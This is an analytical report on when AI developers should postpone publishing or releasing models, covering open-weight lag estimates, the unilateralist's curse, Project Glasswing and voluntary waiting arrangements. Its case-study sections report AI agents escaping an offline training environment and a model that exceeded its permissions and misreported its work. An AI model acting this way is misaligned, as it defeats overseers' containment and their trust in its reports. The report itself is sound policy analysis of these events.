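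Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, an effective fix exists, and the fix can reach the people at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system, so burglars could use the published method much sooner than landlords could protect against it.

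The table applies the framework to a software flaw and to a model that writes persuasive text.

| Question | Flaw in a web browser | Model that writes persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but most fraudsters would not |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, to write a patch | Partly, to train software that detects machine-written text |
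| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and often within weeks | No complete one |
| Does the fix spread? | Yes, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people and institutions have to change their habits |

AI is often harder to defend against because it can imitate people, and much of social life depends on recognising them. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is usually sensible and which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls, and would have the same problems with false alarms and evasion as the detectors for GPT-2's text.

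Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their 2020 argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured that fraction. They also leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

The comparison overstates software's advantage more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

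### How soon does an equal model appear?

A rival developer may release a closed model that matches the postponed one within weeks, but it keeps some control over who uses that model. An equivalent model with open weights removes more of the protection that postponement provides, because its developer has little control over who uses it.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in as few as 5% of recalculations from resampled benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open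 model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The gap between open and closed models may be longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies that build closed models also keep some of their best ones unreleased, which Epoch AI's figures don't include.

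In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. In one, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

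AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there were few of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October, Epoch AI's index of cyber capability put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

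All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, but a developer considering a delay needs to know how long its newest model will remain unmatched. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for example, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

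An unusually large advance may take longer to match. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber capability that it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI later tested the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 together and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

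### What a six-month delay achieves

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software and holds it back for six months. After four months, another company releases an equally capable model with open weights. The delay can protect hospitals for at most four months, because from then on attackers can use the other model.

Suppose also that 1,000 hospitals have vulnerable systems and that attackers will eventually reach every one that remains unprotected. If nobody improves the hospitals' defences, the four-month delay only postpones the attacks on all 1,000. But if the developer gives security teams early access and they secure 150 hospitals a month, 600 will be safe when the open model appears. If they secure only 20 a month, 80 will be.

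Continuing harms are a partial exception. If a model would enable the same amount of fraud every month indefinitely, delaying its release by four months prevents four months of that fraud, even if nobody's defences improve. But once criminals have an equivalent model, further delay adds no benefit.

AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders who can use the best closed models can prepare. A developer that withholds its model from defenders too wastes much of that time. Even with access, defenders need enough staff to fix the flaws the model finds.

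The developer doesn't know when an equivalent model will arrive, and postponing its own release may change that date. Epoch AI measures the lag from the closed model's release, which can be well after the company finished training it. If other developers are advancing independently, a delay won't change when their equivalent arrives. If they learn by studying released models or training on those models' output, a delay slows them too and may protect people for longer.

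### How much harm does one release add?

Counterfactual risk, or marginal risk, is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen through other available means. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to open models in 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

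The estimated harm from a release depends heavily on which alternatives the comparison includes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, then how much the models add. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, 120 with the models already available and 123 after a new release. The models together add 23 attacks a year compared with a world without AI, but the new release adds three to the 120 that would happen anyway.

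OpenAI made the second kind of comparison before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were out. OpenAI compared its model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, among others, but did not train these three further for misuse, so it may have underestimated what a determined attacker could already get from them.

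*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison on release day can't settle the question, because users may later remove a model's safeguards by training it further. It suggests specifying in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing Kapoor and colleagues, says it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open models will pose compared with closed ones.

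Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers shouldn't excuse a publication because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds only a little to existing work. Instead, they should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten developers each release a model that adds three attacks a year, the total is 30, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

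This is a good rule for setting a norm, but it can mislead a developer deciding about a single model. A rival's future release may depend on what others do, so treating it as inevitable helps make it happen. But restraint cannot remove a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can reasonably take existing models into account when estimating how much a delay would protect people now, and still support a rule that would have stopped the first dangerous release.

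### Why one release is enough

When several groups can release the same thing, the group with the most favorable view of releasing it effectively makes the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

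Suppose ten groups have each built the same dangerous model and it would be better for everyone if none of them released it. Each group judges the question independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that a given group holds back is 95%, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one releases the model. In general, for *N* groups that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is

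1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20 groups, the chance of release rises to 64%. Honest disagreement is enough to cause the release, even though every group in this example is careful and wants what is best for the public. With GPT-2, it took only two students to make a full-sized copy public.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evaluation, they tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases falls towards 5%. Real developers also have commercial reasons to release, which would raise each group's chance of a wrongful release above 5%.

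Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Talking first.** The groups share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impractical if they don't know about one another or if the information is itself dangerous.
- **Discounting one's own optimism.** Each group assumes that it is the most optimistic and lowers its estimate accordingly. In one version of their model, a group acting alone should release whenever it expects any net benefit. If four groups could each release, each should wait until its estimate exceeds zero by as much as its typical error.
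- **Deferring to a shared decision.** A group follows an existing rule or a majority vote even if it privately disagrees. If no vote is possible, it can act as it thinks the majority would want.

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments is an example of scientists deferring until they could decide together. If such decisions are made by vote, the result may depend on who takes part. A vote among developers would exclude the people a release might harm and the researchers who never built the model because they thought it too dangerous, so it could favour release.

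Requiring unanimity creates the opposite error. Suppose a release would benefit the public, but any of the ten groups can veto it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one group blocks it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council's permanent members as an example. Under a majority vote, at least six of the ten groups would have to make the same mistake. This would happen about three times in a million if their errors were independent, but much more often if the groups shared a misleading test result.

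One objection to any general rule of conformity is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that societies already punish dissent heavily and that another reason to conform would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. They add that scientists now win prizes for originality, so deference may restrain them less than it once did. The forum essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but says people already understand the danger.

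Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more practical way to decide when the curse matters, which is to ask whether a later check could catch the mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. The curse is most worrying where no later check exists, particularly with new technologies, weak regulation and small chances of enormous harm. By this reasoning, developers should worry much more about releasing a model's weights than about offering it through an API, because they can still correct or withdraw a model behind an API.

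### What waiting costs

A postponed model can't help anyone outside the company and its chosen partners. In the hospital example, suppose the model would give other users benefits worth 10 a month. The public loses 40 in the four months before the open equivalent appears, so the delay is justified only if the repairs made in that time prevent more than 40 in harm. In the last two months, users can turn to the open model, so most of the further loss falls on the developer. A review date would let the developer end the delay once it no longer provides protection.

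AISI notes that open weights let organisations keep their data on their own computers and rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. Estimates of the benefits of open weights are rough. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but they find few studies of what open-weight AI contributes. A short delay would lose only part of that contribution.

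Delay also makes scrutiny harder. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold those laboratories to account. Early access for selected testers, as with GPT-2, only partly makes up for this.

People with early access gain an advantage over those without it. The developer can use the model internally, and its partners can repair their systems before others know what to repair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics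 in a week and a hospital can't. Both points support giving defenders early access, but they lead to different conclusions about whether everyone else should have it too.

In a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence, OpenAI made a broader case against holding models back. It argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems lets people experience their benefits and drawbacks, and gives institutions time to adapt and regulate while the stakes are fairly low. It also argued that developers need to learn from real use because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and that wider access spreads power. If companies kept their systems private until they were very powerful, OpenAI warned, society might have only one chance to get the transition right.

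The case for gradual release is a good argument against long secrecy followed by a large jump in capability. A developer that holds back one model for a year and then releases a much stronger one leaves the public less prepared than if it had released an intermediate model. The argument is weaker against short delays between releases, since institutions need time to respond to one model before the next arrives. It also favours hosted access over open weights, because a developer can't apply what it learns to copies it no longer controls. Learning from experience works only while mistakes are small enough to recover from.

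OpenAI accepted some of these limits. It wrote that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment could shift if deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It also thought that coordinating to slow down at critical moments would probably be important. In the essay, OpenAI called for public standards on when a model is safe to release, but did not specify what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

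## Which AI releases have been postponed since 2025, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the publicly explained decisions to hold back AI models for safety reasons in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main ones. It excludes pauses in training and models held back at the American government's order or request.

| Date | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Who had access meanwhile | How long, and how it ended |
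|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2 | More safety tests, because nobody can recall weights | Unclear | A few weeks; released in August as gpt-oss |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Safeguards against misuse were too weak | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | February to June, by Amodei's account |
| April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Dual-use risk in biology | Selected users | Restricted from launch |
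| September 2026 | The full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Risk of serious cyberattacks | A small group of testers | OpenAI released the rest of the model |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | It did not stay reliably within its permissions | Unclear | Open-ended |
| November 2026 | New frontier models (Anthropic) | Software for detecting misuse was not good enough | Unclear | Until that software improves |

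Safety delays often also reflected ordinary concerns about quality. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for the second time in about a month, according to Silicon UK. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said it wanted a model "we're proud of along every axis". The extra time could also have helped OpenAI beat other open models, which it reportedly wanted to do after DeepSeek's success that year.

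OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done, says Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that keeps trying is also more likely to do things nobody allowed. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay.

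### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. According to Quartz (2026), the company claimed the model could independently find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic later explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports.

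Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give defenders a head start, and names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the members. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program that processes video.

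Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with an older Claude model.

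Progress was slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, checks on 1,752 of the serious ones found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as severe as rated. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A patch took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

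In early June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The hold on general release was nearly over by then. In late May, TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* had reported that Anthropic intended to release the model "in the coming weeks". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. Since Anthropic announced Glasswing only in April, most defenders had about two of those four months to prepare. The same post says an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

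Some restrictions continued after June. The October version of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three access tiers that let security professionals use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer requests blocked. Glasswing members move into one of these tiers. Restricted access began as an emergency measure for one model and is now a regular way to give defenders more help than the public gets.

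### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's public records show few completed repairs. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws patched by maintainers, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude also seems to have overstated the danger. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

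But the ledger probably misses much of the repair work. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 that the ledger listed for all projects in November. Evidently, not all partners that repaired their own products appear in it, and nobody has published a complete count.

Large organisations with their own engineers, such as Mozilla, seem to have benefited more than volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has since built a scanner that maintainers can use to request a check and review the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Reports go out faster this way, but maintainers have to verify them.

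The delay therefore helped protect some widely used software. No one knows how many attacks it prevented, because it is impossible to observe what attackers would have done with unrestricted access to Mythos in February.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times because its models had escaped from controlled environments. The first pause followed the breach of Hugging Face in July. The second began in late September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). An AI agent system training in a supposedly offline environment had reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

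OpenAI had its own agents attack the training environment during the pause. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited outside access, such as logging and authentication. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its developers then issued an update. Training resumed on 1 October, after about a week, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the internet during training, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new barriers.

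OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. A week is a small part of the seven-week median lead Epoch AI measured, though OpenAI had also stopped evaluating its strongest models.

Postponing a release would not have removed the danger that prompted these pauses, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some people proposed keeping such models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't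 make it safe".

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei described several measures that some news reports confused with one another. Two concerned finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The second measure is more unusual, because a developer that postpones a release normally keeps using the model itself.

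The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Johnson's article instead presents it as a delay to a release. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

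The 14-day waiting period is a separate experiment. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), it applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". The company can use the model for safety research immediately. The wait gives people time to study the model before the company uses it to help build the next one.

Anthropic has reason to think its models are already speeding up its own research. Tech Trenches reports that METR's evaluators worked inside the company from August to October and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

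*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of both delays. The table gives the median estimates.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |

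Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The six-week delay has less effect than the shorter wait because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks and can use what they learn in the postponed run, whereas the shorter wait recurs with each model. His estimates are highly uncertain, and they don't measure the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic uses that time to stop a thief from copying its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even though capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

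Outsiders can't easily verify either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

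There is some independent reason to believe the training delay happened. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did reschedule something. Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. They could check whether it observes the 14 days and, if Anthropic lets them, publish what they find.

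### Biological models

Companies can restrict biological models just as they can restrict models that find software flaws. CSET mentions both OpenAI's biological model GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as models that their developers restricted because of dual-use concerns. But many biological models come from universities and research institutes, which usually publish the models' weights. These models are trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules.

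Some developers instead remove dangerous data before training. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, and its university partners released the DNA model Evo 2 with open weights, code and training data. They had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, trained the open version of its ESM3 model without data on viruses and certain toxins, and offered larger versions only through an API.

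Leaving out data is a weak safeguard when a model's weights are open, because users can train the model on the missing data themselves. In a 2025 study, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model improved on other human viruses it had not seen, but it was still only slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Removing the data had made misuse harder, but someone with enough skill and effort could recover some of the missing capability.

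Academic biologists have strong reasons to publish, and they can object when others withhold their work. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures, without the model's code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights.

That March, a group of protein designers had taken a different approach to safety by signing voluntary commitments that included buying DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening happens before a design becomes a physical molecule, so the model itself can stay open. This approach depends on suppliers checking well, and a new design may not resemble anything on their lists.

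Epoch AI found in 2025 that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Many of the rest may be harmless, but the low share suggests that biologists, who paused two kinds of dangerous experiment, have no similar custom for releasing models.

### Other delays, and releases that went ahead

Many model delays have nothing to do with safety. In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the *Financial Times* attributed a delay at DeepSeek to failed attempts to train a model on Huawei's chips. Elon Musk also moved xAI's target for Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to early 2026. These cases show that outsiders can infer little from a missed date. A developer could cite safety when its model is disappointing, or cite technical problems to avoid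 alarming investors about a dangerous one.

Other releases continued while companies called for a slower pace. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI.

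Releasing one model while holding back another can be consistent, because the two may pose different dangers and have different safeguards. But Amodei's argument in September was about the pace of the whole field, and each release gives rivals a new target to beat.

### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power?

When Amodei proposed stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of protecting its dominance or using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. Tech Trenches makes the marketing accusation in detail, based mostly on timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. The prospectus had described the training delay as a business risk, while the essay presented it as responsible leadership. The shares rose about 7% on the morning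 the essay appeared, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

The blog acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic releases models and comments on safety so often that some of these events would fall close together by chance. Still, Project Glasswing was good publicity, because it gave some of the world's largest companies access to an unreleased model and free credits to try it.

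The danger could be real even though the warnings were good publicity. The employees who spoke to Mills were worried in private, and some feared that executives would put profits first. If the warnings were only a sales technique, the people who knew the models best would probably be less alarmed than the public. But anonymous employees who contact a journalist may be unusually worried, so their accounts can't show what most of their colleagues think.

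The cost of restraint is also easy to exaggerate. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, it was on course for revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million in the quarter ending in June, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Engadget. The company gave up part of its lead and sales of its best model, but it had other models to sell. A smaller developer with a single product would find the same delay much harder to afford.

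A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Serving 50 organisations takes far fewer processors than serving millions of people, so a company that couldn't meet demand might prefer to call its limited launch a precaution. But a shortage doesn't fully explain the limits on Mythos. A company that was only short of processors could have charged a high price, but Anthropic gave credits away. It also continued to block certain requests after the general hold ended, and those blocks restrict what people can do with the model, not how much they use it.

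The motive is harder to rule out for the training delay. Postponing a large training run frees processors for paying customers or for improving existing models, so the delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Figures on how it used its computing power between November and January would help settle the question.

### Is postponement a norm yet?

OpenAI and Anthropic both now give vetted security specialists fuller access to their models' hacking abilities than they give the public. This is the closest thing to a norm, because either company would have to explain itself if it stopped.

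Anthropic and OpenAI are still the main companies that postpone entire models, and each uses its own standard. Neither published in advance a test result that would trigger or end a postponement. Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and OpenAI decides when GPT-6.1 Astra meets its bar. OpenAI wrote in November that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which would be unlikely if developers had a working norm. Google was advertising first place for its newest model 12 days before Anthropic announced its pause, with no obvious loss of customers or reputation.

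## Which voluntary arrangements would let a developer wait without losing out?

A researcher who waits can lose credit for a discovery, and a company that waits can lose sales and its lead. Both may also have to explain the delay to people who suspect a publicity stunt. Credit is the easiest of these to protect. A company's lead is harder to protect because it depends on what rivals do.

### Proving priority without publishing

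The Partnership on AI describes a researcher who loses credit for a discovery because they feared misuse and had no way to register the idea without publishing it in full. Scientists in other fields have long had ways to do this. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. The French Academy of Sciences accepts sealed envelopes, and Joliot's group deposited one about chain reactions in October 1939. A journal can also print the date it received a withheld paper, as the *Physical Review* did for plutonium.

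A cryptographic hash makes this possible without a journal or an academy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. A researcher can use one in three steps:

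1. Add a long random number to the finished paper and calculate the hash of the whole file. The random number prevents other people from checking guesses about what the paper contains.
2. Publish only the hash, in a place where nobody can change the date later, such as a newspaper or a public archive.
3. Publish the paper and the random number once it is safe. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and a match proves that the text existed by the earlier date.

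Security researchers already use hashes to show that they knew about a flaw before the vendor released a patch. No major AI conference seems to have a rule for accepting a hash as proof of priority, and without one the proof may be worth little. Colleagues tend to cite the paper they read first, and in Hill and Stein's study the structural biologists who came second lost citations even though the archive had recorded when each team uploaded its structure.

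A researcher could also abuse the system by hashing ten papers with contradictory results and later revealing only the correct one. A public register of how many hashes each person had filed would expose this. A hash also can't show that a result is right or that the person who filed it did the work, so reviewers would still have to check the paper when it appeared.

### Review before publication

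Pre-publication review relieves researchers of a different pressure, that of defending a delay to co-authors and employers on their own. If their institution reviews every paper, they can point to the procedure. The Partnership on AI's 2021 white paper on responsible publication makes six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It recommends that researchers disclose more about their work and routinely discuss its consequences. Research leaders should consider those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify dangers. Conferences and journals should consider a paper's consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

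Praise for finding a danger matters because researchers otherwise lose time and gain nothing by finding one. The Partnership on AI also suggests professional credit for people who spot risks that a paper's authors missed, and a stamp of approval for organisations that follow expert advice.

Researchers can avoid a single institution's review by working elsewhere. In one of the Partnership's scenarios, a talented young researcher chooses an employer without a review process because publishing everything is better for their career. Staff may also avoid a slow process where they already work, so the Partnership recommends identifying low-risk papers quickly and letting them through. A conference's rules are harder to avoid because they apply to every author who submits a paper, though authors can still post the work online first.

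Some existing rules penalize researchers for being cautious. A conference that requires all data to be public may reject a paper because the team withheld its training data, and a grant may require researchers to publish work they have come to think is dangerous. Conferences and funders could easily fix this by allowing exceptions. They would have to ask for reasons, since the Partnership on AI also warns that a company may claim to be publishing responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property.

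### Waiting by default

A developer that postpones a model usually has to give a reason. If it calls the model dangerous, critics may accuse it of exaggerating, as they did with GPT-2, and if it says nothing, investors may suspect the model is disappointing. A default waiting period would remove the need to explain the delay, because every new frontier model would wait the same fixed time unless its developer could justify an exception.

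If all developers wait the same length of time, they also release their models in the order they finished them. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes a similar one on 20 March. If both wait 60 days, they release on 30 April and 19 May, and the first company keeps its 19-day lead. If only the first company waits, the rival releases its model 41 days before the first company does.

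Developers could evade the rule by disputing what counts as finishing or releasing a model. A company could begin the waiting period with an early version and keep changing the model until the period ended, or let the public use the model at once and call it a preview. A workable rule would begin the waiting period when testers receive the final version, and would treat any public access as a release. It would also need to exempt models no more capable than those already available, since delaying them would keep users waiting and protect hardly anyone.

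Computer security has a default delay for publishing flaws, but it is a maximum. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a default minimum, but it doesn't apply to public releases. No frontier developer seems to have adopted a fixed wait before every public release.

### Waiting only if others wait

A company could promise to wait on condition that its rivals do the same. In this invented example, three companies have each built a model that needs more testing. As in the earlier two-company game, the numbers stand for everything a company cares about.

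| What the companies do | Each company that waits gets | Each company that hurries gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three wait | 6 | – |
| Two wait, one hurries | 3 | 8 |
| One waits, two hurry | 1 | 5 |
| All three hurry | – | 3 |

Without an agreement, each company again does better by hurrying whatever the others do, so all three hurry and get 3 each.

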